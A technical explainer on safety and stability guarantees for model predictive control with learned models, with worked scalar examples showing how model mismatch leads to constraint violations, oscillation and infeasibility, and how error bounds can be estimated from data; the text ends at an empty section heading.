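# Safety and Stability Guarantees for Model Predictive Control with a Learned Model

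## How model predictive control works and where its guarantees come from

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system, such as a chemical reactor, a robot arm or a car, by planning ahead with a mathematical model of it. At each time step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, applies the first action, measures the result and plans again. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, process control, energy systems and autonomous driving among the uses of MPC.

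Much of MPC's appeal is that, under certain conditions, the controller provably never breaks the limits on the system (safety) and brings the system to its target and keeps it there (stability). The standard proofs assume that the model predicts the next state exactly. Many engineers now use a learned model instead, with parameters set from data. It may be a linear fit, a Gaussian process (a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction) or a neural network. No such model is exact, so how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which steps of the proofs rely on the model's accuracy.

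### The optimisation problem

The state x is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the action u is what the controller can set. The model f predicts the next state, f(x, u). The stage cost ℓ(x, u) is the penalty for one time step, and it usually grows with the distance from the target and the size of the action. The constraints are a set X of permitted states and a set U of permitted actions. The horizon N is the number of steps in a plan. We take the target to be x = 0, where the system stays at rest under zero action and the stage cost is zero.

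At a measured state x, the controller chooses u_0, …, u_(N−1) to minimise

ℓ(x_0, u_0) + ℓ(x_1, u_1) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V_f(x_N)

subject to

- x_0 = x (the plan starts at the measured state),
- x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k) at every step (the plan follows the model),
- x_k in X and u_k in U at every step,
- x_N in X_f.

V_N(x) denotes the lowest achievable cost. The terminal set X_f, in which the plan must end, and the terminal cost V_f represent what happens after the horizon. Ideally, V_f equals the remaining cost, and Reiter and colleagues note that a good approximation of that cost permits a shorter horizon. Many practitioners set V_f to zero and use a longer horizon instead, which takes more computing time.

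### One cycle on a scalar system

A system with one state and one action is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong:

x+ = 1.2x + bu + w, with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.3, |w| ≤ 0.1 and b = 1.

Here x+ is the next state, b is the actuator's strength, and w is an unpredictable disturbance. Without control or disturbance, any deviation from zero grows by 20% per step.

For now, let w be zero and the model be exact, so f(x, u) = 1.2x + u. Let the stage cost be x² + u² and the horizon N = 2. The terminal set and cost come from a feedback rule called the terminal control law, κ(x) = −0.6x, which turns the system into x+ = 0.6x. This law keeps the action within its limit as long as |x| ≤ 0.5, so that interval can serve as the terminal set. The total stage cost of following the law forever from x is 1.36x²/(1 − 0.36) = 2.125x², which can serve as the terminal cost.

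Suppose the controller measures x = 0.8. The lowest-cost permitted plan is to brake fully twice, with u = −0.3 each time. The predicted states are 0.66 and 0.492, the second just inside the terminal set, and the plan costs 1.770. The controller applies the first input and discards the rest of the plan. The state is now 0.66, and a new optimisation again gives full braking twice, with predicted states 0.492 and 0.290 and a cost of 1.037. The controller again applies only the first input, then re-optimises from the next state.

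The horizon limits where this controller can operate. With N = 2, the problem has a solution only for |x| up to about 0.806, because two steps of full braking from further out do not reach the terminal set. With N = 4, it has a solution for all |x| ≤ 1.

### Why the problem stays solvable

A solution at one step does not guarantee a solution at the next. With the action limit in the example reduced to 0.1 and no terminal set, a two-step plan exists from x = 0.8, through 0.86 to 0.932. One step later, at 0.86, even full braking leads to 0.932 and then 1.018, which is outside the state limit, so the optimisation problem has no solution. The model is perfect, but the violation was three steps away when the controller made its first plan, just beyond its two-step horizon. The course page *Recursive feasibility* demonstrates the same failure on a two-state system whose action limits are too tight.

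Recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The usual way to secure it is to impose a condition on the terminal set X_f, which must lie within X. From every x in X_f, the law κ must also give a permitted action that keeps the predicted next state in X_f. In the example, κ maps |x| ≤ 0.5 into |x| ≤ 0.3, so the condition holds.

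Let u_0, …, u_(N−1) be the optimal plan at x, with predicted states x_1, …, x_N. A dagger marks each line that depends on the system having moved to the state the model predicted.

1. † The controller applies u_0 and the system arrives at x_1.
2. As a candidate for the next step, drop the first action of the old plan and append the terminal law: u_1, …, u_(N−1), κ(x_N).
3. † From the new state, the first N − 1 of these actions retrace the old predictions x_2, …, x_N, which already satisfied the constraints.
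4. † The candidate therefore passes through x_N, inside the terminal set, and the condition on that set makes κ(x_N) a permitted action with a predicted result in X_f.
5. † The candidate satisfies every constraint, so the new problem has a solution.

The same argument applies at every later step. It also implies safety, because each state the system actually reaches is the x_1 of a plan in which x_1 lies in X.

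### Why the system settles

A controller can be optimal at every step and still fail to stabilise the system, because stability depends on behaviour over an infinite future and the controller optimises over only a finite horizon. In the example, if N = 1 and there is no terminal cost, the controller minimises x² + u² over u alone. The best choice is u = 0, and the state drifts outwards until the constraint stops it. Keviczky (2006) gives a two-state linear example in which a horizon of two steps leaves the system unstable, even with a perfect model and no disturbances.

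The remedy is a second condition, this time on the terminal cost. Everywhere in the terminal set, one step under κ must lower V_f by at least the stage cost of that step:

V_f(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ V_f(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)).

The example meets this with equality, because 2.125x² is exactly the cost of following κ forever. The proof reuses the shifted plan.

1. Split the old optimal cost V_N(x) into the first stage cost ℓ(x, u_0), the sum M of the stage costs at x_1, …, x_(N−1), and the terminal cost V_f(x_N).
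2. † At the new state x_1, the candidate costs M + ℓ(x_N, κ(x_N)) + V_f(f(x_N, κ(x_N))).
3. By the condition on the terminal cost, the last two terms add up to at most V_f(x_N).
4. † So the candidate costs at most M + V_f(x_N), which is V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u_0).
5. † The new optimal plan costs no more than the candidate, hence V_N(x+) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u_0).

*A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025), written for mobile robots, makes the same argument by comparing the old and new plans interval by interval. The plans share their middle intervals, and the piece appended to the new plan adds no more than the terminal cost it replaces, so the new plan's total cost is lower by at least the cost of the first interval. This matches the numbers above, where the candidate at x = 0.66 is −0.3 followed by −0.295. Its cost is 1.040, which is 1.770 minus the first stage cost of 0.73.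 Re-optimising lowers the cost slightly further, to 1.037.

This makes V_N a Lyapunov function, a function of the state whose decrease along every trajectory proves stability. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and small near the target, where it cannot exceed V_f. Convergence follows from summing line 5 over time, which shows that the stage costs along a trajectory add up to at most the initial value of V_N (1.770 from x = 0.8). The stage costs must therefore shrink to zero, and so must the state.

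Line 5 also assumes something about the solver. Reiter and colleagues point out that derivative-based optimisers generally find only a local optimum unless the problem is convex, which it rarely is when the model is a neural network. The inequality does not need the global optimum at the new state, however, and the decrease is preserved if the solver starts from the shifted plan and never returns a plan with a higher objective value.

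Every step marked with a dagger relies on the system arriving at x_1. The two terminal conditions have no dagger because they are statements about f, which a designer can verify on paper whatever the real system does. The model therefore needs to be right only at the state-action pairs that the running controller visits, but the optimiser picks those pairs, not the designer. If the system misses x_1 by even a tiny amount, both proofs fail at their first dagger, though the properties themselves may still hold. Zanon (2023), in *Differentiating MPC with applications in Reinforcement Learning*, expects "some form of practical stability" from an inaccurate model, which means that the system settles near the target instead of at it, but proving this takes a separate argument.

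The terminal conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) use neither a terminal constraint nor a terminal cost built on a terminal controller. They extend the cost by a finite tail, optimised online and multiplied by a weight, and certify regions of states in which the problem stays solvable and the system converges. These regions grow with the weight and eventually include any state from which the controller can reach a fixed neighbourhood of the target within the control horizon. The designer therefore doesn't have to find X_f and κ, which is hard for a complicated model. The method still depends on predictions, since the tail is itself a prediction.

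### The safe set of the running example

With the disturbance included again, the safe set contains the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraints forever, whatever errors from the error set W occur. W is a bounded set assumed to contain every difference between the predicted and the actual next state. In the running example, W is the interval |w| ≤ w_max, with w_max = 0.1.

Take a positive state x. The strongest correction is u = −0.3 and the worst disturbance is +w_max, so the next state is 1.2x − 0.3b + w_max. The state fails to grow only if this is at most x, which rearranges to

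|x| ≤ (0.3b − w_max)/0.2,

with negative states following by symmetry. For b = 1 and w_max = 0.1 the bound is 1.0.

If the state exceeds the bound c by an amount d, the worst disturbance leaves the next state at least 1.2d beyond c whatever the controller does, so the excess grows by at least 20% per step until the state breaks its limit. If the state is within the bound, the controller can always keep it there, provided that c is at least w_max. If c is smaller, a single disturbance can push the state out of the interval even from the centre, and the safe set is empty. With w_max = 0.1, this happens when b falls below 0.4. Where the formula gives a c greater than 1, the limit |x| ≤ 1 applies instead.

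For the standard numbers, the bound equals the state limit, so every permitted state is safe, but there is no slack. At x = 1, full braking against the worst disturbance gives 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. The safe set also shrinks quickly, since each 0.1 decrease in b lowers the bound by 0.15 and each 0.01 increase in the worst disturbance lowers it by 0.05. An engineer who believes b = 1 when it is really 0.8 will treat states up to 1.0 as safe, although the true bound is 0.7. Robust MPC, whose plan must satisfy the constraints for every error in W, is the standard way to build such a bound into the controller.

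### Reinforcement learning and the two ways to learn a model

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a controller using recorded states, actions and costs. Researchers usually describe the goal as maximising reward, which is equivalent to minimising cost because reward is negative cost. A policy is any rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state. MPC is a policy because it maps each state x to the first action of the optimal plan.

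The value function V(x) of a policy is the expected total cost from x onwards when the policy picks every action. The action-value function Q(x, u) is the expected total cost of taking action u at x and following the policy afterwards. The best action at x minimises the Q of the optimal policy. Reiter and colleagues show that the V_N(x) of an MPC problem approximates the optimal V, and that solving the same problem with u_0 fixed at u approximates the optimal Q.

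Both definitions usually contain a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost k steps ahead by γ^k. Gros (2025) notes in *RL and MPC* that the classical stability argument needs γ = 1. With γ below 1, even an exact optimal value function changes over one step by −ℓ(x, u) + (1 − γ)V(x+), and the second term can outweigh the first. In the running example, without disturbance or constraints, the optimal policy does not stabilise the system when γ is below about 0.16. Weighting actions ten times as heavily, with a stage cost of x² + 10u², raises this threshold to about 0.59.

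A learning controller must also divide its time between exploitation, applying the current best policy, and exploration, deviating from it to gather information. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability. This is dangerous near a constraint because few actions may be safe there. At x = 1 in the example, only u = −0.3 is safe against every disturbance.

Data can change the model in two ways. System identification fits the model so that its predictions match the data. In the example, it would adjust the estimate of b until 1.2x + bu comes as close as possible to the recorded next states. Reward tuning uses reinforcement learning to lower the measured closed-loop cost, even if predictions become less accurate. It adjusts θ, which includes everything in the controller that learning may change, namely the model, the cost, the constraints, the error set and the feedback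 gain. Zanon describes the usual order as identification first, then reinforcement learning to adapt θ and recover the performance lost to model error. Gros observes that the model with the best fit does not necessarily give the best policy, and that a reward-tuning step sometimes does the opposite of what identification would do. If an estimate of b = 0.8 produced a lower measured cost than the true value of 1, reward tuning would keep 0.8, and the next state would no longer be the x_1 on which both proofs depend.

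## How an inaccurate model leads to violated constraints or instability

A model learned from data almost never predicts the next state exactly, so the system rarely reaches the predicted state x_1, as the proofs of safety and stability require. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021), which covers controllers built on neural networks with internal memory, calls the assumption of an exact model "very strong and not acceptable" in most cases.

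In many plants, model mismatch does no visible harm. When it does, the effect depends on how the error enters the controller's calculations. The error can push the state over a limit, grow over the steps of the plan, leave the optimiser with no plan that satisfies the constraints, or make the feedback too strong.

### Violations at an active constraint

A constraint is active when the plan meets it with equality. Optimal plans often have active constraints because moving closer to a limit tends to improve performance. A chemical plant, for example, may earn most at its highest permitted temperature.

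The running example behaves this way with a horizon of one step and no terminal cost, because the controller then applies no input until the next state would exceed the limit. At x = 0.9, the state would drift to 1.08 without input, so the controller applies u = −0.08 to bring it to exactly 1 according to the model with b = 1. If b is really 0.8, the state reaches 1.016, which is above the limit.

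This failure produces many small violations of the same limit, none larger than the one-step prediction error. If the errors are positive as often as negative, about half of the steps planned to end exactly on the limit end beyond it. A more accurate model makes these violations smaller but not less frequent. To make them less frequent, the designer has to plan with a margin, which is the idea behind constraint tightening.

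### Errors that grow along the plan

A plan feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one, so early errors carry over into later predictions. Suppose that one step of the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. A difference of e then becomes at most L^k·e after k steps, a bound that Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, use in their stability proof. If every step also adds a fresh error of size e, the total after k steps can reach

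e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

In the running example, L is 1.2. Under full braking, a model that assumes b = 1 mispredicts the next state by 0.06 when the true value of b is 0.8. The prediction is off by 0.13 after two steps and by 0.32 after four, which is almost a third of the distance from the target to the limit.

*Robust learning-based MPC for nonlinear constrained systems* (Manzano, Limon and colleagues, 2020) reports similar growth in the error bound for a simulated chemical reactor. The model predicts a concentration by interpolating between recorded data points. Its one-step error bound, estimated from separate validation data, is 0.032 mol/l, not much more than the 0.025 mol/l that sensor noise alone can cause. With L = 1.38, the formula above gives a bound of 0.22 mol/l over a horizon of four steps. The permitted range is 0.574 mol/l wide, so a margin of 0.22 mol/l at each end leaves about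 0.13 mol/l for the planner to use.

Prediction errors do harm by distorting the controller's choice of plan. They do not accumulate in the actual trajectory, because the controller measures the state and restarts its predictions at every step. The terminal constraint and terminal cost are affected most, because they apply to the last and least reliable prediction. If the model's Lipschitz constant L is below 1, the total prediction error never exceeds e/(1 − L), where e bounds the one-step error, so the problem is worst for unstable systems and for models that are steeper than the system they describe. An engineer can see the problem in the logs before the system violates any constraint. Successive plans disagree, especially towards their ends, and the optimal cost V_N does not always fall by the full stage cost at each step, as it would with an exact model.

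### Loss of feasibility

The two-step controller with terminal set |x| ≤ 0.5 has a solution for |x| up to about 0.806. From x = 0.8, it plans full braking and predicts a next state of 0.66. With b = 1, the worst disturbance takes the state to 0.76, where the next problem still has a solution. With b = 0.8, it takes the state to 0.82, where the next problem has no solution because no allowed inputs bring the model's predicted state into the terminal set in two steps.

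The system has not violated a constraint at that moment, since 0.82 is well inside |x| ≤ 1, but the solver returns an error code. The actuator's next action then depends on a rule outside the optimisation problem, such as continuing with the old plan, switching to a backup controller or shutting down. None of the proofs above covers that rule, and the controller uses it when the state is far from the target.

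### An overestimated actuator and a broken limit

Suppose the designer allows for a disturbance |w| ≤ 0.1 but believes b = 1 when it is actually 0.8. The true safe set is then |x| ≤ 0.7 rather than |x| ≤ 1.0. The state starts at x = 0.9, and the controller applies full braking at every step against the worst-case disturbance.

| Measured state | Worst next state according to the model | Actual next state |
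|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.988 |
| 0.988 | 0.986 | 1.046 |

In every row, the model predicts that full braking will lower the state even in the worst case, but the state rises. Braking earlier would have helped, but no action can guarantee safety from 0.9, which is 0.2 outside the true safe set.

Even a disturbance below its maximum can violate the constraint, since a constant w of 0.07, from a steady headwind or a slight slope, takes the state from 0.9 past the limit in seven steps. Without a disturbance, the state returns from 0.9 to the target and nobody notices that b is wrong. A system like this can therefore run for months and then fail in the first long spell of bad conditions.

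The typical symptom is an actuator that stays at its limit while the state keeps moving the wrong way. Prediction errors can give an earlier warning. In each row of the table, the actual state is 0.16 above the model's disturbance-free prediction, more than the 0.1 that the designer allowed for. But the error in b contributes only 0.06 of this, and only under full braking. If the magnitude of the disturbance stays below 0.04, the total error never exceeds 0.1. Near the target, where actions are small, the contribution from b is almost zero, so routine operation provides little evidence about b, which matters most in an emergency.

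### An underestimated actuator and a persistent oscillation

Now take a controller with a horizon of one step whose only cost is the square of the predicted next state. It cancels that state by choosing u = −1.2x/b̂, where b̂ is the model's estimate of b. Without disturbance, the true next state is

x+ = 1.2x − b(1.2x/b̂) = 1.2(1 − b/b̂)x.

A correct estimate of b brings the state to zero in one step. With b = 1 and b̂ = 0.5, the controller applies twice the input it should, which multiplies the state by −1.2 at each step. The state therefore overshoots zero each time and ends up 20% further away on the other side.

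The input limit stops this growth. The controller computes u = −2.4x, which reaches the limit of 0.3 at |x| = 0.125. Beyond that point the action stays at 0.3 in magnitude and the size of the next deviation is 0.3 − 1.2|x|, so 0.125 leads to 0.15, and 0.15 leads to 0.12. The state ends up crossing the target at every step, with |x| between 0.12 and 0.15. Starting from a deviation of 0.01, it reaches this range in 14 steps. An operator sees an action that alternates in sign at or near its limits, although nothing disturbs the system.

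The loop is stable as long as b/b̂ lies between 1/6 and 11/6. This range includes the overestimate from the safety example, where b̂ = 1 and b = 0.8 give a closed-loop factor of 0.24. The model with b̂ = 0.5 implies a safe set of only |x| ≤ 0.25, which is far too cautious. Because overestimating the actuator's effect endangers safety and underestimating it endangers stability, an engineer cannot guard against both by biasing the estimate in one direction.

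With a neural network or a Gaussian process, the slope of the prediction with respect to the action plays the role of b̂. This slope can be wrong even when the prediction errors are small. If the learned model predicts 1.2x + u − 0.005 sin(100u), its error never exceeds 0.005, but its slope at u = 0 is 0.5 instead of 1. The controller that chooses u to make the predicted next state zero also oscillates with this model, but by no more than 0.005, because the true next state is always within 0.005 of the prediction.

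### Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes

A flexible model is wrong by different amounts for different plans. Let J be the true cost of a plan and J + ε its predicted cost. The optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which tends to have both a low J and a negative ε. Even if ε averages zero for every plan, the lowest predicted cost is on average no higher than the lowest true cost, and usually below it.

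Suppose that every plan has a true cost of 1 and that the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest predicted cost then averages 0.85 among 10 plans and 0.68 among 1,000, but the true cost of the chosen plan is still 1. A more thorough search therefore only widens the gap between predicted and true cost. Real models make similar errors for similar plans, which weakens the effect. But an optimiser that searches over continuous actions compares far more than 1,000 plans, and if it follows gradients, it also follows the gradient of ε.

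Model errors can cause constraint violations in the same way, because the search accepts any plan whose predicted states respect the limits, including plans that do so only because the model is wrong. Suppose the data for the running example contain only actions up to 0.1 in size. A flexible model might fit these data well and still wrongly predict that u = −0.2 lowers the state by 0.3 and that stronger actions lower it no further. At x = 1 the optimiser then selects u = −0.2, which seems to match the effect of full braking with a lower objective value. Under the worst disturbance the state moves to 1.1, whereas full braking would have held it at 1.0.

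Errors like this are most likely away from the data, because training reduces the average error at the recorded points and does not penalise bad predictions elsewhere. The interpolation method of Manzano and colleagues assumes that the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance. Ignoring noise, a recorded value then determines the function at distance d only to within L·d, so the possible error grows with the distance to the nearest data point. Without an assumption of this kind, the data do not limit the error between or beyond the recorded points.

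The type of model determines the form of its error far from the training data. A neural network built from piecewise linear units eventually continues in a straight line. A Gaussian process with a standard kernel returns to its prior mean, the value it predicts before it has seen any data. If this mean and the target are both zero, the model predicts that a sufficiently unfamiliar action will take the system to its target, so an optimiser is likely to choose such an action. Engineers can avoid this error by letting the Gaussian process learn only a correction to a simple physical model. The Gaussian process's uncertainty is also high for unfamiliar actions, but this helps only if the controller takes it into account.

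A good score on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a model is fit for control. Held-out data usually come from the same operation as the training data, but the optimiser may soon drive the system outside the region those data cover. The telltale sign is a realised cost consistently higher than the predicted cost despite low validation errors. Moldenhauer and colleagues address this by assuming a bound on the model mismatch only inside a set S, which for a learned model is the region with enough data. They then guarantee convergence only from states where V_N is low enough that the system never leaves S.

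### Why small errors are often harmless

Most industrial MPC controllers optimise as if their model were exact and rely on feedback to correct for model errors. McAllister and Rawlings (2021) describe the resulting robustness, called inherent robustness, as "often sufficient in industrial applications".

The usual way to make this precise is input-to-state stability (ISS), which treats the error w as an input to the closed loop. In the form that Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, gives, the state after k steps satisfies

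|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + σ(largest |w| so far).

The term β depends on the starting point and shrinks to zero over time. The term σ is zero without errors and increases with their size. Small errors therefore keep the system in a small region around the target, and if the errors shrink to zero, so does the deviation. Under the terminal control law, the running example becomes x+ = 0.6x + w, and the right-hand side is 0.6^k·|x(0)| + 2.5·w_max. With w_max = 0.1, the state ends up within about 0.25 of the target.

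MPC often has this property because the shifted-plan proof of stability survives small errors. Suppose that the system arrives at x_1 + e instead of x_1. For a fixed sequence of actions, the total cost is a continuous function of the starting state, so the error raises the cost of the shifted plan by at most some amount σ(|e|). This gives

V_N(x+) ≤ V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u_0) + σ(|e|).

V_N still falls far from the target, where the stage cost exceeds σ(|e|), but the stage cost may not exceed σ(|e|) close to the target, so the system may only approach a neighbourhood of it. Rawlings points out that this argument does not require V_N or the control law to be continuous.

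The shifted plan must also still end in the terminal set. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) ensures this by defining the terminal set as all states where the terminal cost is below some level. The terminal control law then moves even the states on the edge of the set into its interior, which leaves room for an error. In the running example, the law maps |x| ≤ 0.5 into |x| ≤ 0.3, leaving a margin of 0.2. An error of e at the first step shifts the end of an N-step plan by 1.2^N·e, so for N = 2 the shifted plan tolerates any error up to 0.139. The disturbance alone stays below this limit, but adding the error in b raises the total to 0.16, which is why the two-step controller was left without a solution.

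Allan and colleagues require only mild conditions. The model and the costs must be continuous, the stage cost must grow with the distance from the target, and the terminal set and cost must meet the standard requirements. As with an exact model, the solver doesn't have to find the optimum. Under these conditions, the closed loop is ISS if the error is below some positive bound, but the theorem does not give the bound's value. Continuity and the form of the terminal set matter. Allan and colleagues cite Grimm and co-authors, who found nonlinear MPC controllers that stabilise the system with an exact model but fail under arbitrarily small perturbations.

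*The Inherent Robustness of Constrained Linear Model Predictive Control* (Heath and Wills) gives a different sufficient condition for linear MPC: the system is stable without control, zero action is permitted, and the cost penalises actions heavily enough. The running example does not meet it, because its deviations grow by 20% per step without control.

The tolerable size of model error varies widely. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, study the system x+ = x + (1 + θ)u with |u| ≤ 1, which could describe a storage tank. The controller assumes θ = 0 and, with a two-step horizon, applies u = −0.6x, clipped to the input limits. The state converges to the target for every θ between −1 and 7/3, so the controller tolerates an actuator more than three times as strong as modelled. Above 7/3 the state oscillates within bounds, as in the example with b̂ = 0.5. Below −1 the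 input pushes the state away from the target, and the state diverges.

In this example the state converges all the way to the target, which is more than ISS guarantees. Kuntz and Rawlings prove that this holds in general for small model errors if the costs are quadratic, the dynamics are differentiable and the target remains a resting point of the true system. An error in b satisfies the last condition, because its effect disappears when the action is zero, but a constant disturbance does not. Their counterexample, a system with a square root in its dynamics, shows that the result can fail without differentiability. In that system, an error of θ in the actuator's strength, however small, makes the state settle at a distance of |θ| from the target.

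Guarantees with explicit numbers are much more pessimistic. Moldenhauer and colleagues measure mismatch as the prediction error divided by |x| + |u|. They test their theorem on an inverted pendulum, with a model that differs from the true system only through the numerical integration of the equations. For the resulting mismatch of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, the theorem guarantees stability for all horizons of at least 45 steps. An earlier theorem covers the same mismatch only for a narrow range of horizons, because its bound accumulates errors along the whole plan. Moldenhauer and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that a stabilising plan has little cost left in its later part. Even so, their formulas allow a mismatch of only a few millionths in this example, and they acknowledge that the bounds may be fairly conservative. A neural network trained on noisy measurements can be expected to have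 a far larger mismatch, and a learned model can work well in practice even when it is thousands of times too inaccurate for the available proof.

### Why hard state constraints can remove this robustness

These results cover limits on the action but not on the state. Kuntz and Rawlings leave out state constraints because there is "no way to guarantee robust feasibility" for a controller that ignores its model's errors. The terminal control law pulls states inwards, which gives the terminal set a margin for error, but a limit such as |x| ≤ 1 has no such margin. If the plan has x_1 = 1, any positive error puts the measured state outside the permitted set. The next problem then has no solution, V_N is infinite, and the inequality that proves ISS no longer holds. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, prove a robustness result with hard state constraints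 under an additional local continuity assumption.

Allan and colleagues instead soften the state constraints, replacing each limit with a penalty steep enough that the optimal plan respects the limit whenever possible. State limits then no longer stop the solver from finding a plan, and the ISS proof applies, but the controller no longer guarantees |x| ≤ 1. Inherent robustness is a form of stability, and a stable system can still break its limits on the way to the target.

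In the reactor study, for example, Manzano and colleagues simulated several controllers 100 times each with random sensor noise. One controller used a learned model and had a proof of stability, but its optimisation problem did not include the concentration limits, and the concentration fell below its minimum of 0.38 mol/l. A second controller with a learned model planned with the margins for accumulated prediction error. It respected the limits and still reached the target, though more slowly than a controller that had the reactor's true equations. The comparison varies the controller and not the accuracy of the model, so it doesn't measure how quickly violations increase as a model gets worse.

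## Bounding the model's error from data

The reactor controller that respected its concentration limits planned with a one-step error bound, which Manzano and colleagues estimated from validation data. Every guarantee for a learned model needs such a bound or, with several states, an error set W. The bound or set must hold at least at the states and actions that the controller may visit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) turns this requirement into a condition on θ, the safe-design constraint, which requires the prediction plus W to cover every next state that can occur. The follow-up, *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees* (Gros and Zanon, 2020), calls a model that meets this condition "pessimistic", although W may fit the true errors tightly.

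An average test error is not enough to determine W. Suppose the model in the running example has b = 1, the true value is 0.8, and disturbances are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. If the test data come from routine operation, with actions spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the root-mean-square error is 0.0580, compared with 0.0577 for the correct b. The wrong b barely changes the test error, but it raises the largest possible error under full braking from 0.1 to 0.16.

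### Fundamental Limitation 1

The largest recorded error is a better bound than the average, but it may still be too small. Zanon and Gros define η(D) as the probability, given the data D, that the predicted set contains every possible next state for every state and action. Their "Fundamental Limitation 1" is that η(D) cannot equal 1 for any finite dataset unless the set is the whole state space or the designer adds assumptions about the system.

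To see why, suppose a second version of the running example has a gust of 0.5 that occurs once in a million steps on average. A record of 100,000 steps would contain no such gust about 90% of the time, and would then look just like a record from the original system. More data without a gust would make it less plausible that gusts occur, or suggest that they are rarer, but would never rule them out.

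Zanon and Gros therefore claim safety only with probability η(D), which they acknowledge is hard to compute. The data do impose a minimum requirement, since a set that excludes a recorded error is certainly wrong. To get further, the designer must assume, for example, a maximum disturbance or a maximum steepness of the dynamics. The methods below differ mainly in what they assume and in whether a false assumption would be noticed.

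### Compressing the record of errors

Even checking the minimum requirement can take a lot of computation. A controller with a high sampling rate soon records millions of transitions, and each one is a constraint on θ. Zanon and Gros shrink this dataset in three steps.

1. Fix a linear model Ax + Bu + a, where a is a constant offset, and store only the error of each transition, w_k = x_(k+1) − (Ax_k + Bu_k + a). With n_x states and n_u actions, this takes n_x numbers per transition instead of 2n_x + n_u.
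2. Keep only the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex set around all the errors. Any convex W that contains the corners also contains everything between them.
3. For each new error ŵ, find the smallest possible sum of weights z_i ≥ 0 for which ŵ = z_1w_1 + z_2w_2 + …, where the w_i are the stored corners. If the sum is at most 1, ŵ lies inside the hull and the controller can discard it. Otherwise ŵ joins the stored points. (The test assumes that zero lies in the hull, which standard fitting methods ensure.)

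Zanon and Gros prove that no smaller selection of the data preserves the same constraints on W. In the running example, the smallest and largest errors are enough, however long the record is. With more states, the number of corners can keep growing as the record gets longer, so the planner normally uses a simpler set drawn around the hull.

The compression works only while A and B stay fixed. If learning changes them to Ã and B̃, each stored error changes by (A − Ã)x_k + (B − B̃)u_k, which depends on the state and action at which it occurred. Take three transitions of the running example with a true b of 0.8:

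| Action u | Disturbance w | Error if the model has b = 1 | Error if the model has b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.140 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.084 | −0.08 |
| −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.030 | −0.09 |

The third error lies between the other two under the first model, so the controller discards it, but it is the most extreme of the three under the corrected model. The controller therefore has to keep the full record of states and actions and recompute every error after each change to A or B. A change to the offset a does not affect which errors are extreme, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

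### How often new errors exceed old ones

Suppose that the designer takes the largest of n recorded error magnitudes as the bound. The chance that it will hold is easy to calculate if the errors are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely, and continuously distributed, so that ties have probability zero. Consider the n recorded errors together with the next m. The largest of all n + m is equally likely to be in any position. At least one new error exceeds the old maximum exactly when that overall largest error is among the new ones, which has probability

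m/(n + m).

With n = 999, the next error exceeds the bound with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 errors exceeds it is 1,000/1,999, or about 50%. A controller that acts ten times per second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Lowering the chance to 1% for those 1,000 steps would require 99,000 recorded errors. If the designer instead uses the interval between the smallest and largest signed errors, a new error can fall outside it at either end, and the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 does rises to about 75%.

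The calculation does not limit how far beyond the bound the new error can be. In the running example it cannot be far, because the disturbance has a limit, but in the version with gusts it could be 0.4. When an error falls outside W, Zanon and Gros immediately enlarge the set to include it, but the controller has already made its current plan with the smaller set.

### Set-membership identification

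If the designer knows a limit on the disturbance, each transition also says something about the model's parameters. Set-membership identification keeps every parameter value that could have produced the data and discards the rest. In the notation of *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025), one transition leaves the values θ for which

x_t − A_θ x_(t−1) − B_θ u_(t−1) lies in 𝔻,

where 𝔻 is the assumed set of disturbances. The intersection over all transitions contains the true parameters if 𝔻 is right and the system really has the assumed form.

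In the running example only b is unknown. Suppose its true value is 0.8 and the controller brakes fully from x = 0.5 while the disturbance is 0.05. The next state is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.41. With |w| ≤ 0.1, this is possible only if b is between 0.30 and 0.97, which excludes b = 1. A second full braking step, with a disturbance of −0.08, restricts b to between 0.73 and 1.40, so the two steps together place b between 0.73 and 0.97. A step with an action of 0.05 would have left an interval of width 4.

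The weak point of this method is the assumed limit on the disturbance, which may be too low. If the designer had assumed |w| ≤ 0.05, the two steps would have given intervals of 0.47 to 0.80 and 0.90 to 1.23. These do not overlap, which proves that an assumption is wrong. With |w| ≤ 0.07, the intervals are 0.40 to 0.87 and 0.83 to 1.30, and they intersect from 0.83 to 0.87. This looks like an excellent estimate, but it excludes the true value. A small intersection may therefore result from either good data or a disturbance limit that is too low.

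*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) instead builds the parameter set from a statistical result. It computes a region around the estimated parameters, with a radius that is valid for a finite number of samples, then encloses the region in a box and intersects that box with the previous one. The resulting boxes never grow, and with high probability they all contain the true system's parameters.

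### Lipschitz bounds

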